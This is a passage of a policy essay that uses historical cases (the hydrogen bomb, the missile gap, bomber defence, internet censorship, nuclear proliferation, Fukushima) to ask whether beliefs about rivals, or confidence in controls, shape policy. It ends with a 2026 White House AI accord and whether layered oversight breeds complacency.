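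Andrei Sakharov, who joined the Soviet project in June 1948 and became its most inventive designer, believed that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, would have pressed on even if Truman had said no. He wrote in his memoirs that they would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov was then a junior physicist with no access to Stalin's thinking, but the documents support him. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* notes that Soviet leaders "did not need any persuasion" to build the bomb. Bundy found no sign that they hesitated, and wrote that neither Oppenheimer nor his colleague James Conant ever gave a solid reason for thinking the Soviet leaders would follow an American example.

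Even so, the United States may have had little to lose by waiting. It set off its first multimegaton explosion on 1 November 1952, and the Soviets tested a thermonuclear device the following August. Strauss thought this narrow margin proved Truman had acted just in time. But the Soviet device yielded only 400 kilotons and used a different design. The Soviet Union tested its "first full-fledged H-bomb" in 1955, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb*. The physicist Herbert York compared both sides' tests and concluded that the Americans could have waited until August 1953 to act and still kept level. In his article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he judged that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically right.

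If York was right, the United States needed little trust to hold back. Suppose a country that holds back alone can easily catch up, so that its score in the assurance game rises from 0 to 1.8, just below the 2 that each side gets when both race. Holding back then makes sense if the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in six, instead of two in three. If Sakharov was right about Stalin, the chance was below one in six, but trusting Stalin would have lowered the United States' score by only 0.2.

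Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought that no president could have survived politically if he had held back and the Soviets had then tested the bomb. He believed Truman was right to go ahead, given the choice his advisers presented, but criticised them for giving him only two options.

A third option, close to what Fermi and Rabi had proposed, was an agreement that neither country would test a thermonuclear bomb. Both could have continued theoretical work, but neither could have been sure that its weapon worked without a test that the other would notice. Nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to explain their idea further, and the officials who prepared the decision never studied it. Bush took up a similar idea in 1952 and urged Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, to prevent the first test, but by then the programme had too much support to stop.

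Bundy didn't claim that Stalin would have agreed, and Sakharov's account suggests that he would not have. But Stalin died four months after the American test of 1952, so a president who had postponed it could have asked Stalin's successors instead. They had not yet tested a thermonuclear weapon, and ten years later they signed a treaty against atmospheric nuclear tests that relied on detection from a distance.

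### Do rivals react to each other?

A false belief about a rival can become self-fulfilling only if the rival responds to what the believer does. Several American strategists doubt that the Soviet Union responded much. Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1974 that high estimates of Soviet forces had not made American planners overreact. The United States had let its missile numbers level off, partly to encourage Soviet restraint, but the Soviets had kept building until they had more. He rejected talk of a race between countries "moving in quite different directions".

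*A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) cites two once-secret studies that support him. A RAND study finished in 1973 found that the two sides had responded to each other slowly and in ways too varied to fit any general theory. A Pentagon history completed in 1981 found that neither side had closely imitated the other and that budgets, technical limits and the preferences of military organisations had shaped both arsenals. After the Cold War, Soviet officials told interviewers that their build-up had happened mainly because a powerful commission wanted to keep weapons factories busy and stable.

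In *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, Trachtenberg (2020) lists cases in which one country showed restraint and its rival still built more weapons. Britain cut back its naval building in the early 1900s, and Germany built more warships. In 1972 a former American official predicted that a treaty limiting missile defences would leave the Soviets "little excuse" to build more ICBM sites, but their stockpile of nuclear weapons then grew quickly. Harold Brown, defence secretary under Jimmy Carter, said in 1979, "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

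These writers want the United States to keep or enlarge its nuclear forces, and Trachtenberg helped run defence policy in the first Trump administration. Their evidence still rules out a simple spiral in which each side automatically copies the other. It is much weaker against the claim that rivals influence each other at all, a claim that Costlow and colleagues accept. Even if the Soviets kept building regardless of what the Americans did, they may have built more when the Americans built more, and Brown's remark doesn't address that. Trachtenberg also credits Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defences in space with pushing the Soviet Union towards reform, which would be a very large reaction, though not the one Reagan's critics had feared.

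The order of 10 June 1948 is a clear case of one side responding quickly to what it thought the other was doing. The RAND and Pentagon studies looked for patterns across many programmes over decades, so they could easily find a loose connection overall even if a few decisions depended heavily on a rival.

Costlow and colleagues also point out that China kept a small nuclear force for about half a century while the United States and the Soviet Union had far larger ones. They use this to show that American weapons don't dictate what other countries build. It counts just as much against the claim that a country must race when its rival is ahead, because China was far behind for decades and chose not to race.

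### Which beliefs made themselves true?

These beliefs were all about something people could change, so they meet the first of the three tests for a self-fulfilling verdict. The other two tests are that action followed the belief and that the outcome would otherwise have been different. The table shows whether the three American beliefs and the Soviet belief of 1948 meet those tests, and whether each came true.

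| Belief | Did officials act on it? | Did it come true? | Would the outcome have been different without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany is racing to build an atomic bomb | Yes, though the project continued without it | No | Germany would still have had no bomb |
| The Soviet Union is ahead in missiles | Yes, though the build-up continued without it | Not at the time, but in numbers by about 1970 | Possibly |
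| The Soviet Union will build a hydrogen bomb even if the United States does not | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| The United States may be close to a superbomb (Moscow, 1948) | Yes | Yes, four years later | Probably not |

In none of the four cases did belief in a rival's lead clearly make itself true. The fear that Germany was ahead was false and stayed false. Truman's advisers were right about the Soviet Union, but their forecast didn't create the Soviet programme, which was already under way. The Soviet leaders of 1948 overestimated how far the Americans had got, and the Americans did later build the hydrogen bomb. But Truman ordered the all-out effort after the Soviet atomic test, and nobody has shown that Washington knew of Stalin's secret order.

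The missile gap comes closest. American officials falsely believed that the Soviet Union had more missiles and acted on that belief, and the Soviet Union did eventually take the lead in numbers. To show that the belief caused this, a historian would need Soviet documents from the early 1960s that cite the American missiles as the reason for building so many. The interviews suggest that the Soviet Union built them to keep factories busy, but officials who had run a ruinously expensive programme might remember its causes selectively.

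Acheson's advisers all assumed that the Soviets were going ahead with a hydrogen bomb, and they were right. But the United States never found out whether the Soviets would have accepted a mutual ban on tests, because neither government raised the idea with the other.

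## When did belief that control was hopeless shape policy?

In 1932, while about sixty governments were in Geneva discussing how to limit bombers, a senior British minister told Parliament that they were wasting much of their time. In 1950, by contrast, nobody in Washington asked Moscow about a ban on hydrogen bomb tests. In 1963, John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might soon have nuclear weapons. In 2000, Bill Clinton dismissed China's attempts to control the internet.

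Events turned out better than the British minister and Kennedy had feared, and China controlled the internet much more effectively than Clinton had expected. But pessimism about control affected policy very differently in the three cases.

### "The bomber will always get through"

Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister then in the cabinet as Lord President of the Council, told the House of Commons on 10 November 1932 that "no power on earth" could protect the man in the street from being bombed. Baldwin (1932), in *A Fear for the Future*, explained that defenders would have to search up to hundreds of cubic miles of often cloudy sky for aircraft flying at 20,000 feet or more. He said the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours.

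Baldwin was just as gloomy about rules. The proposals to make bombers smaller, to spare civilians or to ban bombing had reduced him to "despair", because he thought a country facing defeat would break any promise. In the First World War, the British had protested when the enemy used gas and bombed towns, but had soon done both themselves. He also said that mankind had never been known "to go back on a new invention". A few minutes later he said he knew of at least three inventions that had been proposed for use in that war but never used.

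He didn't want his listeners to give up, though. He thought the world should abolish its air forces if it could. But airliners could carry bombs, so somebody would have to control civil aviation too, and he said "nobody knows quite what it means". He asked the countries with air forces to find out.

A week later the British government proposed an international study of the question. In March 1933 it presented a draft treaty that banned bombing except for "police purposes" in outlying regions, meaning the colonies. So Baldwin's own government was still asking for a ban he had called futile. The government also set conditions. In Hansard (1933), the official record of Parliament, Baldwin repeats a colleague's statement that international control must not hamper the growth of civil flying.

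The talks collapsed after Hitler's government walked out in October 1933. The British exception for the colonies had made agreement harder, and France would not disarm without guarantees against Germany. Baldwin's pessimism adds little to this explanation, and it did not end hopes of controlling aviation. The historian Waqar Zaidi has shown that British and American internationalists kept proposing international control of aircraft until the end of the Second World War, when some turned to atomic energy.

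Winston Churchill instead complained that Baldwin had aroused alarm without offering guidance or a solution, according to *Discussion in the House of Commons*, a cable that a New Zealand newspaper printed in March 1933. *It’s that quote again — II* (2019), a study of how people used Baldwin's phrase on the history blog Airminded, quotes a writer who accepted that no real defence was possible and concluded that Britain needed enough aircraft to retaliate. Baldwin had expected this reaction, saying that fear might deter people from war but was "much more likely to make them want to increase armaments".

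Britain began to expand its air force in 1934 and spent heavily on bombers. Germany's growing air force was reason enough to expand, but the belief that fighters could not stop an attack strongly influenced the choice of bombers over fighters.

In *The Shadow of the Bomber* (1980), the historian Uri Bialer traced the same fear through British diplomacy up to 1939. By 1937 official planners thought that a German air offensive might kill 600,000 people in sixty days. In September 1938 the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told his cabinet that he had flown up the Thames on his way back from seeing Hitler and imagined a German bomber on the same course. At the end of that month he agreed at Munich to let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia. German air force planners had just concluded that they could not defeat Britain from the air with the aircraft they had. The fear of bombing certainly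 made war look worse than it would have been that autumn, but Chamberlain had other reasons to avoid it, including a small army and dominions that did not want to fight, so he might have made the same agreement anyway.

### Looking for a defence anyway

Baldwin was close to the truth when he said that no expert in Europe believed in a defence against bombers. The experts changed their minds because a few officials kept looking for one. In June 1934 A. P. Rowe, a scientist at the Air Ministry, read its files on air defence and warned that Britain would probably lose any war that began in the next ten years unless scientists found a new way to help. The ministry set up a committee under the chemist Henry Tizard. In February 1935 Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins showed that radio waves reflected from a bomber could reveal it several miles away.

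By 1940 a chain of radar stations along the coast showed controllers where the raiders were. The controllers directed fighters to meet them, so pilots no longer had to search hundreds of cubic miles of cloud. The fighters shot down too many aircraft for the Germans to continue daylight raids. At night the bombers usually did get through. They had killed more than 40,000 civilians by May 1941, but this was far below the planners' estimate, and Britain kept fighting.

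If the Air Ministry had accepted Baldwin's claim that the bomber would always get through, it would have had no reason to pay for research on stopping bombers. They would then have got through by day as well, and people would have thought he had been right. This was a real possibility, since in December 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence, had to overrule the Air Staff to get more of the money spent on fighters.

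Baldwin was closer to the truth about treaties. Both sides bombed cities in the Second World War, regardless of what they had said beforehand. But he had also cited poison gas as a weapon that no convention would stop, since countries were already preparing for gas attacks, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited. Neither Britain nor Germany dropped gas on the other's cities. Fear of retaliation probably explains this better than the protocol does, but it still shows that restraint was possible even in a war for survival.

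### The internet that nobody could govern

John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the rock band the Grateful Dead, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* on 8 February 1996. He told governments that they had no moral right to rule the internet and no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". He was angry about the Communications Decency Act, which President Clinton signed that day and which made it a crime to show indecent material to children online. His anger suggests that he was not entirely sure the law would be unenforceable.

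Four years later Clinton used a similar idea when he urged Congress to give China permanent normal trade status as it joined the World Trade Organization. Clinton (2000), in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, said that the number of internet addresses in China had grown from 2 million to 9 million in a year. He said the Chinese government was trying to crack down on the internet, wished it "Good luck!", and compared the effort to "trying to nail Jell-O to the wall". He also said that the genie of freedom would not go back into the bottle, a metaphor that witnesses and senators later applied to AI.

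Clinton was careful about the rest of his case, saying that trade would not guarantee political reform and that China would choose its own path. But he also said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand". CFR Education's *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China* treats the speech as the clearest statement of this theory. Congress passed the trade bill later that year, but American exporters had lobbied hard for it and might have won without Clinton's argument about the internet.

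China's leaders evidently believed that they could control the internet. That September they made internet companies responsible for removing forbidden content. They also blocked foreign sites at the few gateways that connect China to the rest of the world, adding Facebook and Twitter in 2009. China now has more than a billion internet users and one of the strictest censorship systems in the world.

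China's censorship works even though some users get round it. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave students at two Beijing universities free tools for reaching the uncensored internet. Nearly half never used them, and almost none of the others spent time on foreign news sites unless the researchers gave them a further incentive. Clinton had assumed that people would use whatever freedom the technology gave them.

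The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu explained in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) why Barlow was wrong about enforcement. A government can put pressure on the service providers, search engines and payment companies that have staff or money within its borders, so it doesn't have to reach every user or foreign website.

One of their main examples is a French case against Yahoo in 2000. People in France could see Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo's auction site, which French law prohibited. Yahoo said that it could not keep French users out, but three experts consulted by the judge found that it could identify about 70% of them from their internet addresses, and nearly 90% if it also asked users for their nationality. Yahoo later banned most such items from its auctions, though it denied that the ruling was the reason.

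The timing gives little support to the idea that American companies enjoyed light rules because people believed the internet was ungovernable. The best-known of those rules, Section 230, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress passed it as part of the same act that provoked Barlow's declaration, so the declaration cannot have inspired it. Its sponsors were responding to a New York court that in 1995 had treated an online service as the publisher of its users' messages because it tried to moderate them. The Supreme Court struck down the act's indecency rules in 1997 mainly because they restricted too much lawful speech between adults.

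In 1997 the Clinton administration issued a policy on electronic commerce that called for the private sector to lead and governments to avoid "undue restrictions". The administration argued mostly that regulation could slow the internet's growth. Congress still regulated when it wanted to, and in 1998 it passed two laws, one to protect copyright online and one to protect children's privacy. The European Union, facing the same technology, had adopted broad rules on personal data in 1995.

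American lawmakers would hardly have bothered with either law if they had thought the internet ungovernable. Free-speech law, hopes of growth and the industry's wishes did more to keep regulation light than Barlow's idea did, though his idea may have made light regulation look realistic.

### Kennedy's forecast

At a press conference on 21 March 1963, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a nuclear test ban treaty after years of failure. Kennedy said his hopes were "somewhat dimmed" (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He kept working for a treaty because he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975.

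People who quote Kennedy often leave out the condition. The Strategist's *Is nuclear proliferation back?*, for example, says he warned that "the world would have 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s". This presents the top of his range as a firm prediction and omits the remedy he was arguing for.

According to the Council for a Livable World's account of the warning, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a limited test ban on 5 August 1963. The ban still allowed underground tests. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and those that had them promised to negotiate towards disarmament. By 1975 China and Israel had joined the original four nuclear-armed states, and India had exploded a nuclear device, bringing the total to seven. Today there are nine.

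### Did the alarm prevent the spread?

The political scientist Nicholas Miller has made the most detailed case that believing control was hopeless shaped policy. His *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (2015) describes an American government that did not at first oppose every new bomb. President Eisenhower was keen to share nuclear weapons with his European allies. In September 1961 a State Department memo even recommended helping India to test a bomb, so that a friendly Asian country would have one before China did.

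China tested a nuclear bomb in October 1964. Soon afterwards, President Johnson set up the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary. It had to decide whether to judge each country separately, as Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, and several others wanted. Rusk's deputy, George Ball, suggested a pool of nuclear weapons on which India or Japan could draw. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, replied that nobody could control "selective proliferation" once it began. If friends got the bomb, their rivals would want it, and then their rivals' rivals.

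The committee agreed with McNamara. It recommended a treaty with the Soviet Union, limits on the supply of nuclear technology, security guarantees and sanctions. It was worried, but it told Johnson that a major American effort had "promise of success in halting or retarding the spread". Johnson ordered work on such a programme in June 1965, and the superpowers had agreed the main terms of the NPT by the end of 1966.

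Miller thinks the danger was real. According to The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), which quotes him, India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all began moving towards nuclear weapons after China's test, and American efforts were important in stopping all of them except India. On this view, Kennedy's forecast was partly self-defeating, because officials who feared a chain of new nuclear states acted to prevent it. Later scholars concluded that the fear had been foolish because the chain never happened.

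Miller concedes that it can be hard to tell whether officials wanted a stricter policy because they feared falling dominoes, or talked about dominoes because they already wanted a stricter policy. A scholar who discussed his work for H-Diplo/ISSF also doubted that 1964 was such a sharp break, because some officials had been quite worried before then, as Kennedy's press conference shows.

### Or was the forecast always too high?

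Kennedy's intelligence agencies expected much less proliferation. In June, three months after he spoke, CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) concluded that nuclear weapons would not spread widely over the next ten years. The analysts thought that eight countries besides France had the money and skill to build a nuclear force in that time, but that only China had started on weapons. A few days after China's test, another estimate named India as the only new country likely to build them, according to the Wilson Center. Both estimates, made before the NPT, were nearly right, though they underestimated Israel.

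*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a survey of six decades of nuclear proliferation forecasts, found that they were usually far too pessimistic, and that independent experts did worse than the intelligence agencies. In the early years, forecasters mostly asked which countries could build a bomb and paid too little attention to which ones wanted to. Every country that got the bomb had been named in at least one forecast, but the forecasts also named far too many other countries, and their dates were often wrong.

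These two explanations are compatible. Suppose that Miller is right and that Japan, Taiwan and Australia would all have had the bomb by 1975 if Washington had done nothing. There would then have been ten nuclear states instead of seven, still five short of the bottom of Kennedy's range. To reach 15, those three bombs would have had to push at least five more countries into building their own within about a decade. McNamara's argument allows for that, but what happened after other countries built bombs is evidence against it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Israel's bomb did not set off a chain reaction of proliferation among its neighbours, all of them rivals. So alarm probably kept a few countries from getting the bomb, but most of the shortfall from Kennedy's range would have happened without it.

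The NPT is only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb. France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all refused to join in its early years, and Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the treaty in that period to a white picket fence. Its inspectors later missed some secret programmes. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020) gives equal weight to American promises to defend allies, which made them feel less need for a bomb, and to sanctions on countries caught trying to build one.

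Alarm also did harm. Yusuf found that exaggerated forecasts of Soviet forces encouraged arms control but also gave the American military a reason to build far more weapons than deterrence required. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has warned that saying proliferation is unavoidable if Iran gets the bomb "could become a self-fulfilling prophecy", because it gives other Middle Eastern governments an excuse to build their own. A forecast that a dozen countries may soon have the bomb may lead an official in Washington to try to stop them, but it may also lead an official in one of those countries to decide not to be the last to get it.

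### Alarm and despair

Pessimism about control can mobilise people by making them expect a worse outcome if they do nothing, or discourage them by making them expect to achieve less if they act. How bleak the forecast is doesn't determine which effect it has.

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 50% chance of avoiding a danger if she does nothing and a 70% chance if she acts. Acting would then gain 20 percentage points. If one adviser persuades her that the chance is only 20% if she does nothing but still 70% if she acts, acting would gain 50 points. If another persuades her that it is 20% if she does nothing and only 25% if she acts, acting would gain just 5 points, and she may well spend her time on something else.

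Kennedy spoke like the first adviser. He named a remedy, the test ban, along with the governments negotiating it and the Senate, which would have to approve it. The dates he gave were close enough to cause worry but far enough away to leave time for a treaty. Gilpatric's committee likewise gave Johnson a list of measures along with its fears. Baldwin spoke like the second adviser when he discussed bans on bombing. The one remedy he took seriously was control of civil aviation, which nobody had worked out. He finished by telling the young men of the world that they alone would be responsible if the bombs fell, though they had no organization through which to act together.

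Rowe was as gloomy as Baldwin about air defence, but he told a ministry that it needed new science and had perhaps ten years. The ministry could also develop radar without anyone's permission, using some money and a field near Daventry, while a ban on bombing needed Hitler's agreement. This difference may have mattered more than how anyone phrased the warning.

Barlow and Clinton fit the scheme less well, because they thought that control would fail and were glad of it. Chinese officials were the ones who might have felt discouraged, but they had remedies, the power to apply them and a strong wish to stay in office. A claim that something can't be controlled is unlikely to deter a government that badly wants to control it and can test the claim.

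Three cases cannot establish which of these conditions matters most. The search for radar and the campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons both had a remedy, someone to carry it out and enough time, so these cases can't show whether two of the three would have been enough. It is also easier to judge afterwards whether a remedy was "available". In 1934 a sensible official could have called Rowe's hope for new science wishful thinking. These cases are also famous because their forecasts were striking and wrong. Warnings that had no effect, or that proved correct, are harder to find.

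The nuclear case is the most encouraging for anyone who wants to govern AI, but it had an advantage that AI may lack. Under the NPT, the superpowers asked other countries to forgo nuclear weapons while keeping their own. A treaty to slow frontier AI would require the leaders in AI to hold back too, as a ban on bombing would have required of the leading air powers in 1933, when Britain still wanted an exception for bombing in its colonies.

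## Can confidence that AI is governable breed complacency?

A. P. Rowe's warning of 1934 started the work that led to radar. If he had read the same files and told the Air Ministry that its defences were sound, it might have done nothing. Complacency is a fall in effort or vigilance caused by confidence that a problem is under control. It could undermine the rules for AI in four steps:

1. Someone with authority says that the danger is under control.
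2. People who could strengthen the controls believe this and come to see the danger as smaller.
3. They spend less on the controls, test them less and ask fewer questions about them.
4. Something puts the controls to the test, and they fail.

A failure alone doesn't prove complacency. If engineers build a dam too low, it will overflow however much they worry afterwards. To blame complacency, one has to show that people would have done more if they had been less confident. They may have cut their effort after being told the danger was under control, or ignored warnings they would otherwise have followed. In the second case, the control was weak from the start, and people didn't repair it because they were confident. An official may also claim that a danger is under control as an excuse not to pay for anything better.

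The earlier example in which public confidence made rules less likely to succeed assumed that confident people relax. Researchers have tested a similar assumption about climate policy.

### An easy remedy for a hard problem

In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on how the offer of an easy remedy affects support for a carbon tax. The easy remedy was a "nudge" that would give households renewable electricity unless they opted out. In the first experiment, half of the 201 participants could only accept or reject a tax of $40 a ton. The other half could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Adding the nudge cut support for the tax from 70% to 55%.

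Later experiments varied how participants heard about the tax's costs, and in some of them all participants answered questions about both policies in a different order. The table shows the share who supported the tax.

| Participants and question | Tax alone, or tax first | Nudge also on offer, or nudge first |
|---|---|---|
| Public, first experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Public, costs not stressed | 72% | 63% |
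| Public, costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
| Public, costs stressed, repeated | 45% | 26% |
| Public, with a nudge about pensions instead | 44% | 44% |
| Public, order varied | 61% | 43% |
| Public policy graduates, order varied | 76% | 59% |
| Public, order varied again | 70% | 60% |

The gaps of 10 points or less could each be due to chance, but all of them are in the same direction. The pension nudge made no difference, so people weren't just reluctant to pick two policies at once. The result for the graduates matters most for AI, because over half of them had held jobs in which they influenced public policy.

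Participants in the first experiment thought the nudge would work about as well as the tax, when the tax would cut emissions far more. That belief gave them a good reason to prefer the cheaper policy. In the last experiment, Hagmann and his colleagues told some participants how little the nudge would achieve before asking about it. In that group, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who heard about the nudge without this information. So the nudge reduced support for the tax because people overestimated what it would achieve. Support for the nudge itself barely changed when they were told.

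Seth Werfel tested whether people's own efforts could reassure them in the same way. Many Japanese households had saved electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. In experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan, published in 2017, Werfel asked a randomly chosen group to report what they had done to save energy. This group was then less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among those who had done more.

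Other researchers have had mixed results. Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, describes an experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties, in which reading about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste also lowered support for climate policy. But *Moderating spillover* found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely had this effect, and only under certain conditions, one being that the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals and not on industry. In Germany, Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz told some of their roughly 650 participants that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. Those people paid more to offset carbon emissions than the others, apparently because the idea alarmed them. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) recommends presenting small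 actions as steps towards a larger goal.

An easy remedy seems most likely to weaken support for a harder one when the easy one looks safe and sufficient and the harder one would burden people personally. Safety rules for a few AI companies would cost most voters very little directly, so voters may be less tempted by an easy remedy for AI than by one for climate change. Executives have a stronger motive to believe that voluntary measures are enough, because their companies would have to pay for the rules. So do some lawmakers, who fear that their states would lose investment.

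### The safety myth

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. A tsunami roughly 14 metres high then flooded most of its backup generators and switchboards, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for waves of about 6 metres.

An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the Fukushima nuclear accident was a "profoundly manmade disaster" that people could have foreseen and prevented. In 2015, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that a major cause was the widespread assumption in Japan, known there as the "safety myth", that nuclear plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was unthinkable. Plant operators accepted the assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it.

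The myth made it awkward to improve safety. Companies and officials had assured residents near the plants that a serious accident would not happen, so any new precaution could look like admitting they had been wrong. The parliamentary commission found that one official body had told operators they need not prepare for a long loss of all electrical power, and had then asked them to write the justification for this. When that body considered wider emergency zones in 2006, in line with international advice, the nuclear regulator objected that the change would worry residents. TEPCO feared that stricter rules would help people who sued to close its plants.

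In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used a government panel's earthquake forecast to calculate that a tsunami at the site could reach 15.7 metres. Their managers thought the forecast was unproven. They asked a society of civil engineers to study the method further and built no new defences while they waited. TEPCO gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

This is good evidence that people ignored a warning when they had time to act on it, but it is harder to show that they did so out of confidence. The commission put much of the blame on collusion between TEPCO, the regulators and the government. The managers could also have delayed a sea wall simply because it would have been expensive. In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives, accepting that they could not have foreseen such a large wave.

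The Onagawa nuclear plant, which belongs to another company, was closer to the centre of the earthquake and met a tsunami of similar height, but its reactors shut down safely, mainly because the company had built them on ground nearly 15 metres above the sea. TEPCO had cut its Fukushima site down from a bluff of about 35 metres to 10 metres in the 1960s, before the plant had a record that anyone could grow complacent about, so complacency doesn't explain the original weakness. It may help to explain why TEPCO left so much electrical equipment in low-lying rooms for forty years, since moving it uphill would have cost much less than a wall.

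### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, but it had no inspectors. A government that suspected another of cheating could consult that government or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and within about two years set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that served a secret weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

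The American and British governments knew that the biological weapons treaty was a weak control when they agreed to it, so misplaced confidence didn't make it weak. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections, and both governments thought that a treaty without them was better than none. President Richard Nixon had already given up America's biological weapons in 1969, because his advisers thought they added little to its nuclear forces, and he mocked the treaty in private.

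Confidence may have mattered more after April 1979, when anthrax from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade Nixon's officials to give up biological weapons, found this explanation plausible for some years. He later led the investigation that disproved it by showing that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. People who valued the treaty had a reason to hope that the Soviet Union was complying with it, though little other evidence had reached the West.

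But the American government was openly suspicious from 1980, and the programme continued for about twelve more years. Britain learned how large it was only when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. More vigilance would have achieved little without a right to inspect the laboratories, so the Soviet case is mainly an example of a control that was never adequate.

Inspectors can be overconfident too. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material Iraq declared. In 1990 the agency's head of safeguards, Jon Jennekens, called Iraq's cooperation "exemplary". After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting for years. The system concentrated on declared material, so even anxious inspectors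 might have missed the rest. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which requires countries that accept it to provide more information and let inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples.

After Iraq, governments could strengthen an existing organisation with trained inspectors, laboratories and records. The Biological Weapons Convention had no such organisation. Its members negotiated over inspections for six years, until the United States rejected the draft agreement in 2001.

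### "They can self-regulate"

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September 2026 that AI companies "can self-regulate" and did not need the government to tell them to slow down. If that confidence makes him complacent, it could matter a great deal, because he has great influence over which bills the House votes on.

But he didn't sound entirely complacent. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports that in the same conversation he said he wanted independent auditors and transparency from developers. Two days earlier, he had told CNN that the companies could not agree on what the guardrails should be, and that Congress knew less about the technology than they did. Phifer's *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (2026) reports that Johnson told NBC he would recall the House to vote on AI "if we had a solution".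 These remarks express more doubt about Congress than confidence that AI is safe.

Johnson had also opposed strict rules before his remark about self-regulation. In March 2026 he said that America would win the AI race if government resisted "the siren song of control" and industry acted as a patriotic partner, as Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race* reports. On the morning of 29 September he told CNBC that he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary. Stan (2026), in *'I hope it's voluntary'*, notes that he also expected product liability law, which lets injured people sue, to keep companies in check. He was therefore relying on courts as well as promises, but courts normally award damages after someone has been harmed, which is little help against a catastrophe.

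### The White House Accord

Later that day Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promised four layers of protection:

- Controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems.
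- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently.
- A committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The companies also promised to meet and agree on standards. But the government has appointed no common auditor, and there is no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), found no formal way to enforce it.

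Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the accord should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended. Whether it should depends partly on whether the people in each layer of protection work as though nobody else were checking. Suppose a company's internal team and an outside auditor would each independently catch 80% of dangerous faults. Together they would catch 96%. If each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only half, together they catch 75%, which is less than the internal team would have caught alone.

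Nobody outside the companies can yet tell how carefully the new auditors work, but there is some evidence on whether the accord displaced stronger rules.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft House bill that would override some state AI laws for three years. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November, seven weeks after the accord, Trahan published an outline of a version that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls this part of "a run of setbacks" for the technology industry. The November elections, in which Democrats won the House, probably influenced the change more than the accord did. Still, one would expect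 the opposite change if the accord had satisfied Congress.

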